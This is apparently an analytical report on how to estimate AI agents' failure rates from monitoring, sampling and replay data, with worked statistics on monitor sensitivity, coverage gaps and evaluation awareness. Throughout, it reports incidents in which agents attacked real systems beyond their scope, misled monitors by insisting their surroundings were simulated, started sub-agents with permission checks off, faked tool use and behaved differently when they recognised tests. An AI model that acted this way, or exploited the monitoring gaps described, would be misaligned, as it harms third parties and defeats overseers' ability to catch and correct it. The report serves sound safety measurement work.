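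Dividing 1,000 alerts by tens of millions of trajectories gives an alert rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The true failure rate could be lower, because many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own red-teaming and unconfirmed alerts may be false alarms. It could also be lower if the two counts use different units, since one conversation can contain several trajectories. Failures that the monitor missed would make the true rate higher.

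The zero at the highest level looks like a very strong result. If OpenAI had drawn 10 million trajectories at random from a much larger log and read them perfectly, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 3 million. But the monitor covered nearly the whole population, so there is hardly any sampling error, and almost all of the uncertainty is about the monitor's sensitivity. If k serious failures happened and each had a chance s of triggering the top alert, the chance that none did is (1 − s)ᵏ. The table gives the largest k for which that chance is at least 5%:

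| Sensitivity to the most serious failures | Failures compatible with no alerts |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 |

These limits are the same for one million trajectories as for fifty million. They assume that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each failure. If it never recognises some kind of failure, the zero count puts no limit on how often that kind happened. The zero count also excludes traffic outside the monitor's reach, which was less than 0.1% of the total. For 20 million trajectories, that could be nearly 20,000, mostly from custom or local setups that may differ from the rest.

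### Agreement with employees' reports

OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with some that nobody had reported. The monitor's sensitivity could still be below 100%. GovAI argues that outsiders can learn little from this result if employees catch only the obvious cases.

Suppose 20 of 100 failures are obvious. The monitor flags all 20 and 8 of the other 80, so its sensitivity is 28%. Employees report 10 of the obvious failures. The monitor has flagged every reported failure, but it missed 72 others.

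The monitor found 28 failures, including all 10 that employees found. Estimating the total from this overlap, as in the earlier example with two judges, gives 28 × 10/10 = 28, which implies that the monitor missed none. This estimate is unreliable because the failures that employees notice are also the easiest ones for the monitor to find.

The number of reports matters too. If the reported cases were typical of all failures, a monitor with only 74% sensitivity would still flag ten out of ten about 5% of the time. It would have to flag thirty out of thirty to put the lower limit on its sensitivity at 90%. A company can get better evidence by reading a random sample of unflagged trajectories, or by planting transcripts that contain known failures, including subtle ones.

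### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic has published several assessments that rely partly on monitoring. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". Its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic argued, in part, that it would have expected to see warning signs if earlier models had been consistently pursuing dangerous goals. The weight this absence of warning signs deserves depends on how much of the models' activity Anthropic examined and how well. In the April update, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its monitoring and said it hoped for better coverage.

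Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gave sampling rates for two monitors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog post, describes them, as does *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), which quotes the monitoring section at length. The first monitor, Claude Opus 4.6, read only what the agent wrote and covered most internal users' outputs that included extended thinking. It read all such outputs from the most common scaffolds (the programs that run a model as an agent) and 5% of others that showed signs of tool use. The second monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, also read the prompt. It covered everything the first monitor flagged, plus random samples at different rates.

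If Anthropic samples a share f of some traffic and k failures occur there, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. For the rates in the August report:

| Internal traffic | Share sampled | Chance of including any of 10 failures | Chance of including any of 100 | Failures needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potentially impactful tool calls on common coding scaffolds | 25% | 94% | nearly 100% | 11 |
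| Outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| All traffic (not applied consistently) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | about 15,000 |

A failure in the 0.2% group has a 1 in 500 chance of being in the random sample. The 25% figure understates coverage on the common scaffolds, because the first monitor can also pass transcripts to the second. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reach the second monitor.

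These percentages apply to individual prompts and outputs, and an episode can contain hundreds of both. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake at step 100 of 200 and Anthropic samples each step independently at 0.2%. If the monitor can recognise the mistake only in the output that contains it, the chance of sampling it is 0.2%. But an agent's prompt often includes the whole history so far, so any of the 100 later steps would also show the mistake, and the chance rises to about 18%. A mistake at the last step still has only a 0.2% chance. Sampling is therefore more likely to include mistakes that come early or in long episodes, and these are also the cases where a monitor has to search the most text.

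thezvi is sceptical of the report's argument that a model would have to attempt something catastrophic, or at least think about it, many times before succeeding, and that the company would catch it at least once. The table shows where this argument is strong. On common coding scaffolds, 11 separate attempts are enough for a 95% chance that the random sample includes one. In the 0.2% group it takes about 1,500. An agent that deletes a database needs only one attempt, so the argument gives little reassurance about failures of that kind.

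### From a flag to a human reader

A sampled failure can still be filtered out later in the pipeline. After the two monitors, a second stage filters out common false alarms and summarises what is left. Researchers then read around 50 trajectories a week. According to thezvi, the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also removed most of the true positives.

A failure reaches the final list only if it is in the sample, the monitor flags it and the filter keeps it, so the rates for the three stages multiply. If the sample includes 25% of failures, the monitor flags 80% of those and the filter keeps 40% of the flagged failures, only 8% of failures reach the list. The monitor's 80% flag rate, reported alone, would be ten times that share. GovAI criticised Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flagged synthetic attack transcripts without reporting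 how many of these reached human review.

The 50 trajectories read each week can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the pipeline selects the most worrying ones it can find. If researchers instead read 50 random trajectories a week for a year and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/2,600, or about 0.12%, but they would almost certainly catch fewer problems that way.

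Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes reviewers who dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments as false alarms. Those flags were on environments, so they don't give an error rate for reviews of agent transcripts. But if transcript reviewers dismiss real failures in the same way, the number of confirmed failures will be too low even when the screen catches those failures.

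### Failures that no monitor could see

One incident in the August report is close to the standard example of a serious failure. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use, and its automated offline monitoring did not cover the sub-agents. The company learned of the incident because of the damage.

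Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check this against. The incident's inclusion probability was zero, so even perfect monitoring of the sampled traffic would have missed it. Failures that people discover by their effects are also a biased sample of unmonitored failures, because an agent that copied the same jobs elsewhere might have left nothing to notice. The August report also excluded some non-coding uses from offline monitoring, though Anthropic logged most of that traffic and could still sample it later.

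A log with no flags may mean only that flags weren't being recorded. The August report disclosed that traffic from contractors who rate Claude's answers had run for eleven months without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. This traffic came to about 133 million exchanges, according to ai.rud.is. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags, so a count of flags would have been zero however much dangerous content there was. Anthropic later ran another model over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding red-teaming, this flagged 62, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This case involved people using a model rather than agents failing at tasks, but a company can also mistake missing records for an absence of agent failures if it doesn't record when its monitors were running.

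In the report, Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents in which its models had acted against real computer systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). ai.rud.is states that all of these incidents happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the July incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a test run by AISI, but it may be right about evaluations that Anthropic ran itself. The 31 August post confirms a broader gap, as Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

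### Four incidents and two denominators

Anthropic later searched the logs of those evaluations again, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A faulty configuration had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their prompts that they had no access. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked in a letter which models and dates the scan covered and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents.

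In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access but that the search had missed. The incident had been in the logs for about seven months. A better monitor applied to the same 141,000 transcripts would not have found it, because the list of transcripts to examine was incomplete. Counts of failures in recent months can keep rising as people search further.

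Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and logs of sub-agents. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Six of the runs belonged to the three incidents from the first scan:

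| Count | Transcripts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six runs | 141,000 | about 1 in 23,500 |
| Seven runs | 481 million | about 1 in 69 million |

The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because it includes hundreds of millions of transcripts in which Claude probably had no chance to attack anything real. The first is closer to a rate among runs where the failure was possible, although it leaves out the transcripts that the first search missed. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because the models had instructions to hack a target and ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Four of the six runs in the first row came from one test and attacked the same company, so the six are much weaker evidence than six unrelated failures would be.

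Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the second scan works. But a scan that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and unknown incidents may be harder to detect than known ones.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts could not settle how many failures the scan missed. If reviewers read 3,000 of the 472 million and found nothing, up to 472,000 failures could remain. To lower that limit to 100, they would have to read about 14 million. A better reason to trust the first stage is that an agent can hardly attack a website without an address appearing somewhere in the transcript. For failures this rare, searching for something that the failure almost has to leave in the transcript is much more useful than random sampling.

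The second stage depends on a model's judgment, and an agent's own claims can mislead such a model. Anthropic tested newer offline monitors, separate from the scan, on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. They caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the agent's repeated claim that its surroundings were simulated led them to judge that nobody was being harmed. Three incidents are too few to estimate sensitivity, but the monitors missed the one that worried Anthropic most.

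### What companies would have to publish

GovAI recommends that companies report the share of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, and the share of synthetic attack transcripts that the monitoring sends to human review. Outsiders could use both figures to convert a count of confirmed failures into a rough estimate of the total. Suppose a company confirms two failures in traffic sampled at 25% and none in other traffic sampled at 0.2%, and that half of the failing transcripts in each sample reach a reviewer. The traffic sampled at 25% then contains an estimated 2/(0.25 × 0.5) = 16 failures. The estimate for the traffic sampled at 0.2% is zero, but the upper limit is 3/(0.002 × 0.5) = 3,000.

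Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the thinly sampled traffic. Monitoring all of the first part would barely change the combined limit, but raising the 0.2% to 2% would reduce the 3,000 to 300. A single overall coverage figure would hide this, so GovAI is right to ask for coverage by type of deployment.

The synthetic transcripts are the weaker part of the calculation. If real failures are harder to recognise than planted ones, fewer than half of the real ones will reach a reviewer and the estimates will be too low. Companies could check this by publishing what reviewers found in a random sample of transcripts that the monitor had not flagged. Readers would also need the number of episodes of each type to turn the number of failures into a rate.

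Coverage figures also help in interpreting changes over time. In its 31 August post, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It had also built a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment as they happen, and was working on controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. If monitoring of some group of episodes goes from 0.2% to 100%, the number of flags rises 500-fold even if the agents behave exactly as before. Blocking can reduce the number of completed failures without any change in the agents' behaviour, so a company should count blocked attempts separately.

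### Pinterest's daily samples

A measurement system can be designed to cope with changes like these. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, samples content every day to measure how much of it violates its policies. The statistical problem is similar to the one with agents, since violations are rare and there is far too much content for people to check. Pinterest uses score-based probability sampling. A model scores each item, items with higher scores are more likely to be selected for labelling, and the weighted estimate described earlier corrects for the unequal chances of selection.

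Score-based sampling handles a change of monitor better than counting flags does. Suppose one monitor flags 2,000 agent episodes a month and its replacement flags 4,000. The increase alone doesn't show whether the agents got worse. With score-based sampling, a new monitor changes which episodes people are likely to read, but the recorded selection probabilities change too, so the estimate stays unbiased as long as every episode has some chance of being selected.

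The weights can't correct for a change in how cases are labelled. If reviewers become stricter, or a company switches to a different labelling model, the measured rate can change even though the content hasn't. Pinterest's system therefore includes checks for labelling drift. One general way to check is to relabel a fixed set of reference cases from time to time and compare the new labels with the agreed ones.

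When failures are rare, a reference set for checking reviewers needs many more clean cases than failures. Suppose 0.1% of episodes fail, and reviewers recognise every failure but wrongly call 0.01% of clean episodes failures. If that error rate rises to 0.06%, the measured failure rate goes from about 0.11% to 0.16%, an apparent increase of almost half. In 6,000 clean reference cases, reviewers would make 0.6 errors on average before the change and 3.6 after it, which is just enough to notice. A drop from 90% to 60% in the share of failures that reviewers recognise would be obvious with only 100 known failures. The reference set also has to change as new kinds of failure appear, because reviewers who agree perfectly on old cases can still disagree about new ones.

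### Transluce's two sources of sessions

Even with good labels and correct weights, an estimate applies only to the population that the sample came from. Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, examined 8,600 coding sessions for severe monitor evasion, meaning serious attempts by an agent to avoid oversight. It found such attempts in 1.9% of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and in 0.0% of its own sessions.

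Chance is an unlikely explanation unless Transluce had very few sessions of its own. If the true rate were 1.9% in both groups and sessions were independent, a sample of 155 sessions would contain no cases only about 5% of the time. But the sessions may not be independent. If a few projects with an unusual setup produced most of the cases in the public collection, the 1.9% would be much less certain than if it came from the same number of independent sessions.

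The two groups may also differ in how often the agent meets a block it could try to evade. Suppose an agent tries to get around a permission check in 10% of the sessions where one blocks it. If checks block the agent in 19% of the public sessions and in none of Transluce's, the rates will be 1.9% and zero, even though the agent behaves the same way in both. Comparing only sessions in which the agent was blocked would test this explanation. If Transluce's sessions contained no blocks, they would provide no evidence about how the agent responds to one.

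Other differences could contribute to the gap. People who share their sessions publicly may choose harder projects, give their agents wider permissions or supervise them less than a research laboratory does. Session lengths may also differ, and a longer session gives an agent more opportunities to misbehave. The two groups may include different models, or the same models at different times. Comparing sessions with the same model, task and length would show how much of the gap those three factors explain, though some combinations might appear in only one group.

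The gap could even come from errors in the judging. If a judge wrongly flagged 1.9% of clean public sessions and almost none of Transluce's, the results would look the same as if the agents had behaved differently. Mohl and colleagues found a similar problem with CVE-Bench, where tasks that require hacking led scanners to flag nearly every transcript. Reviewing each group separately in two stages would show whether the judge's errors explain the gap.

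Pooling the 8,600 sessions would not produce a more general rate, because the result would depend on how many sessions came from each source. For a company that runs a million coding sessions a month, the public rate of 1.9% would mean 19,000 cases of severe evasion a month. Transluce's own rate of 0.0% would mean fewer than 500, since any rate below 0.05% rounds to 0.0%. The company could find out which rate is closer to its own by reviewing a few hundred of its sessions, chosen at random. At a rate of 1.9%, 300 sessions would contain about six cases on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%.

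## Records and tests: how agents' behaviour has changed

A company that measures the failure rate in a random sample of its own sessions must decide how long to rely on the result. An agent's behaviour can change during a run, between model releases, and between tests and real use. Researchers have measured some of these changes, which bias estimates in different directions.

### Success on longer tasks

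Much of the debate about how agents perform on longer tasks uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR ran agents on 170 tasks, such as software engineering and cybersecurity problems, and compared their success with the time the tasks take a human. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds in half its attempts. The failures in these data are unfinished tasks, which are far more common than rare failures such as a deleted database, but the data are relevant to whether a hazard measured in short episodes applies to long ones.

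Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. The task length that an agent completes 80% of the time should also be 32% (ln 0.8/ln 0.5) of the length it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant chance of failure predicts. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

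By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had changed his mind. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which have a parameter k for the direction of the hazard. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. The estimates for agents clustered around 0.6. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two views give these success rates:

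| Length of task | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

If the hazard falls, a constant-hazard forecast is too pessimistic about tasks longer than the horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones. The two forecasts differ most where people need high reliability. Under a constant hazard, the longest task that the agent completes 99% of the time is one that would take a human 52 seconds. Under the falling hazard, it is one that would take a human 3 seconds.

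Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such a curve can't establish that the hazard falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of eight hours and the other half have one of 30 minutes. Success rates would be 58% at one hour, 45% at two hours and 25% at eight. Each task's hazard is constant, but the overall hazard would appear to fall from 42% in the first hour to 23% in the second and about 9% an hour after that, because only the easier tasks still have much chance of success at long lengths. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and mixed difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53, close to the 0.6 that had changed Ord's mind.

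Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a run. In Zhao's model, one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ), where Z is the task's difficulty, t is its length and s is a constant. Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)ᵏ), which is also the chance of one success on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), succeeding in both of two runs of a one-hour task should therefore be as common as succeeding in one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rises (k > 1), the matching length is less than two hours.

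For the leading models in METR's data, the median estimates of the matching length are about 1.3 hours in an older release and 1.4 hours in a newer one, which suggests a rising hazard. In the older release, this held for all five leading models, with 95% confidence for each. In the newer one, it held for nine of ten in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people instead of estimating their times.

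The result also depends on the assumptions that tasks of different lengths have the same mix of difficulty and that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. METR's data contain no task at two lengths, so we can't use them to check this. Long tasks may be harder per minute. It is not yet clear from the data whether a constant hazard overstates or understates failures in long runs. Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths, which would answer the question directly.

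### Instructions that lose their effect

Experiments on instruction-following show behaviour changing in a clearer direction. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), the worst-affected model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It carried out required actions, such as including a status line, 100% of the time throughout. One likely reason is that the model can copy a required line from its earlier replies, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no text to copy.

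This matters because many serious failures consist of doing something forbidden. A five-turn test of Mistral Large 3 would have found violations 27% of the time, a third of the rate at turn 25. A team that checked only the required status line would have seen no decline in compliance. Only some models showed this decline.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) gives an example from a newer model. At turn 9, a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product costing more than $50. At turn 17, it recommended headphones for $349. Failures to apply a numerical limit many turns after it was set made up 63% of all failures to follow logical rules in the study, and they occurred in five of the seven models.

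When agents fail more often in longer episodes, length is not always the cause. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model, broke rules more often in 16-turn episodes than in 8-turn ones, and most of the increase came in the later turns. But the longer episodes also required it to track seven changes of state instead of three. In the 16-turn episodes, the model broke the rules in 28.5% of attempts when it did not reason before acting and 4.6% when it did. A company that turned reasoning off to save money could therefore invalidate its old estimate of the failure rate without changing the model.

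Agents can also move away from the goal they were given. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured this over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted more in settings that combined long runs with pressure towards another goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent agents resisted such pressure well in a simulated stock-trading task. But when they took over a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction.

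For these agents, the hazard depends more on what has already gone wrong than on elapsed time. A test that always starts from a clean history will therefore underestimate failures in long episodes, where an earlier mistake is more likely. The same problem can arise if a company updates its model while episodes are running, because the new model takes over episodes that already contain the old one's mistakes.

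Anthropic found a similar effect when it assessed the four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. It restarted Mythos 5 near points where the model had taken harmful actions, and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40% after three turns. Without the reminder it never stopped. Anthropic chose these points because the model had behaved badly there, so the percentages can't be used to estimate its behaviour in ordinary runs, but they show how quickly an instruction can lose its effect.

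The change can be abrupt. Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers early on, in about 15% by action 250 and almost never by the time it published a malicious software package around action 1,400. Around action 1,690, the software running the agent shortened its history to fit its memory limit, and the figure jumped back to about 40%. These are answers, not actions, but they suggest that behaviour can shift abruptly when software shortens an agent's history. A test that ends before the history is first shortened can't measure this effect.

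### From one model to the next

A failure rate measured on one model applies to the next only if the two behave alike. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, and the rates of 11 of them rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In another case, "calculator hacking", the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. This first appeared with GPT-5.1, so GPT-5's record would have shown no sign of it.

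The direction of change varies. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), simulated use of its internal coding agents showed more misaligned behaviour in most categories with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. Anthropic's newest models mostly did better than the ones involved in its incidents. Anthropic restarted nine models just before a harmful action in three of the transcripts and measured how often each did not go ahead on the next turn:

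| Model restarted | Mythos 5 transcript | Internal research model's transcript | Opus 4.7 transcript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model in the incident | about 23% | near 0% | about 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | about 80% | about 25% | about 48% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | about 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 85% | about 75% | about 82% |

Opus 5 looks like the safest model in the first transcript and one of the least safe in the second. Two of the oldest models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, held back about 85% of the time in the second. A team that fitted a trend through successive versions would get a different trend from each transcript.

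The comparison also favours the newer models, because the set contains only transcripts in which an older model misbehaved. Suppose two models fail equally often but in different situations. If testers restart both in the situations where the first one failed, the first will look worse. Collections of past failures are useful for checking whether a developer has fixed a known problem, but they tend to understate how often a new model fails, since it may fail in situations the collection doesn't include.

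OpenAI has evidence that collections of prompts on which earlier models misbehaved are poor at forecasting changes in misbehaviour. Its own collection, "Challenging Prompts", consists of real prompts. For misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, results on these prompts correctly predicted whether the rate had risen or fallen only 54% of the time.

Rates can also rise within one training run, as the exploit rate did in EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment. Anthropic found training transcripts in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, but this biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on. A developer that tests an early checkpoint and releases a later one therefore can't assume that the rate stayed the same or that it rose.

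### When a model recognises a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. Evaluation awareness means that a model judges that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, test episodes are no longer a representative sample of its behaviour in use.

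Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, describes the usual inference from tests to use as a stationarity assumption, namely that the model follows the same or nearly the same policy in both. If it doesn't, more tests of the same kind can't correct the error. Let a be the share of test episodes that the model recognises, r₁ its failure rate in those and r₂ its failure rate in all others. The test measures

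a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of the tests it recognises (r₁) and 1% of those it doesn't (r₂). If the share it recognises (a) rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured failure rate falls from 0.98% to 0.81%. The model appears 17% safer, although its behaviour in ordinary use is the same. If it recognised every test, the measured rate would be 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in ordinary use.

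Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly referred to being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples in two groups of alignment tests, against 0.018% in real ChatGPT traffic. When they gave GPT-5.2 a finished transcript and asked whether it came from a test, it answered yes for at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests and for 5.4% of real conversations. The first measure counts only unprompted mentions, and neither measures how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

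Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. Evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as without the evidence. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet.

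When an agent recognises a test, the estimate can also be too high. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might hold back more often in a real setting, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated too, so Anthropic is rightly cautious about applying the 30% to real use.

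### Replaying past traffic

OpenAI tries to avoid the problem by testing models on real conversations. It picks a random user message from recent ChatGPT traffic, removes everything after it and has an unreleased model write the next reply. An automatic grader labels the replies, and the share labelled as misbehaviour is the forecast for the released model. After the release, OpenAI checks the forecast by running the same grader on the model's real replies. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

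Across three releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories of banned content for which Challenging Prompts exist, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for estimates from those prompts.

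Overall, the replays predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave no better than assuming the same rates as GPT-5.2. The replays were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially, but for only 3 of the 9 that did not. They can still be useful because assuming no change can never predict an increase. That assumption works well when little changes, but nobody knows in advance which categories will change.

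The largest error was an underestimate. OpenAI forecast calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real system. They calculate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

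Replay is also of limited use for rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. An agent that fails at one step in every 10,000 episodes of 200 steps has a failure rate of 1 step in 2 million, a tenth of this limit.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change what they see next. Suppose the old agent listed the files in a folder and the new one deletes one of them. The log contains no response to the deletion, and its later listings of the folder still include the deleted file. Running the new agent on live systems would produce realistic responses but could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

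OpenAI addresses this by having another language model simulate the tools' replies. It tried this on about 120,000 internal coding trajectories and used a third model to distinguish real continuations from simulated ones. Without extra information, the simulator fooled the third model 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4's failure rates in simulation also roughly matched its real ones.

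This is encouraging, but the simulation covers only the final turn of each trajectory. The original transcript also helps less when the new agent takes a different path, which is when a forecast is most needed. Because a replay starts from a history that the old model wrote, the forecast will be too high if the new model continues the old one's mistakes, as in *Inherited Goal Drift*, and too low if the new model would have made earlier mistakes that the old one never did.

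### Failures that arrive together

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents that shared messages took part. These counts give an estimate of 58% for the chance that an agent joins, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points if the agents acted independently. But one agent's messages could influence hundreds of others. With a correlation of only 0.1 between agents' outcomes, the design effect is about 121, so the 1,200 agents provide as much information as ten independent ones, and the standard error rises to about 16 points. The incident is only one observation for estimating how often a test of this kind leads to an attack.

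Failures that occur together are easy to detect but hard to forecast. Reviewers who read a random 1% of episodes are almost certain to see at least one failure from an outbreak of 700. In a month without an outbreak, however, they learn little about the next one even if they read every episode. If outbreaks happen independently of one another, the rule of three applies to outbreaks instead of episodes. A month without an outbreak is then compatible with an average of up to three a month, or 2,100 failures if each outbreak has 700. A year without one lowers the limit to one outbreak every four months, even if the agents ran many millions of episodes.

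Agents' failures can cluster even when the agents don't exchange messages. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and isolating those tests from the internet would have prevented all of them. Repeated runs of the same task also tend to have the same outcome. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the runs in a set either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of sets, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

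### Separating the agent from its surroundings and its judge

When a measured rate changes, the cause may be the model, its tasks, its tools and permissions, or the judge that labels the episodes. Anthropic's replays show that changing the surroundings can greatly change the rate even when the model stays the same. In replays that started from the point where Opus 4.7 discovered a real company's website, the model interacted with the site about 69% of the time. This fell to about 23% after Anthropic added a banner stating that access was not permitted, and most of the remaining interactions were read-only. An explicit instruction to stay away reduced the rate to zero.

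Tools can have as large an effect. Anthropic's internal research model attacked other organisations after its assigned target had shut down. In every replay where Anthropic gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it gave up within four turns of discovering the shutdown. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the command from working. Counting that incident as evidence about the model alone would overstate how often the model attacks when it has a working way to stop.

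Sometimes a developer changes its judgment of behaviour it has already recorded. On 30 July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. After studying the same transcripts more closely, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. This change would raise a yearly count of misaligned behaviour, although the agents had done nothing new.

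Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error by changing one thing at a time, and the same approach extends to the model and the judge:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 in real use and replayed on its own traffic | Differences between the replay software and the real system |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own traffic and on GPT-5.2's | Changes in users' requests and the earlier turns |
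| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, both replayed on GPT-5.2's traffic | The change of model |
| The same transcripts labelled by the old and the new judge | The change of judge |

The last comparison requires the fewest resources. Suppose a company's old judge flagged 20 of 10,000 randomly chosen episodes in March, and a new judge flags 60 of 10,000 in June. When the company runs the new judge on the March transcripts, it flags 40, so half of the apparent increase comes from the change of judge. Reviewers can read the 20 or more March transcripts on which the judges disagree. If these contain real failures, the March rate was too low, and if they are false alarms, the June rate is too high.

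To explain the remaining increase from 40 to 60, the company can run the June agent on the March tasks, with the March tools and permissions. If the new judge flags about 60 of these runs, the agent has changed, and if it flags about 40, the tasks or tools have. Chance makes this comparison less certain than the one between the two judges, which labelled the same March transcripts. The difference between two such counts from separate sets of runs has a standard error of about ten.

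All this requires the company to keep a random sample of old transcripts, including the tool outputs, and to keep the old judge available. It should also keep the old agent. Because that agent doesn't change, if it suddenly does worse on a fixed set of reference tasks, its tools or the judge must have changed.

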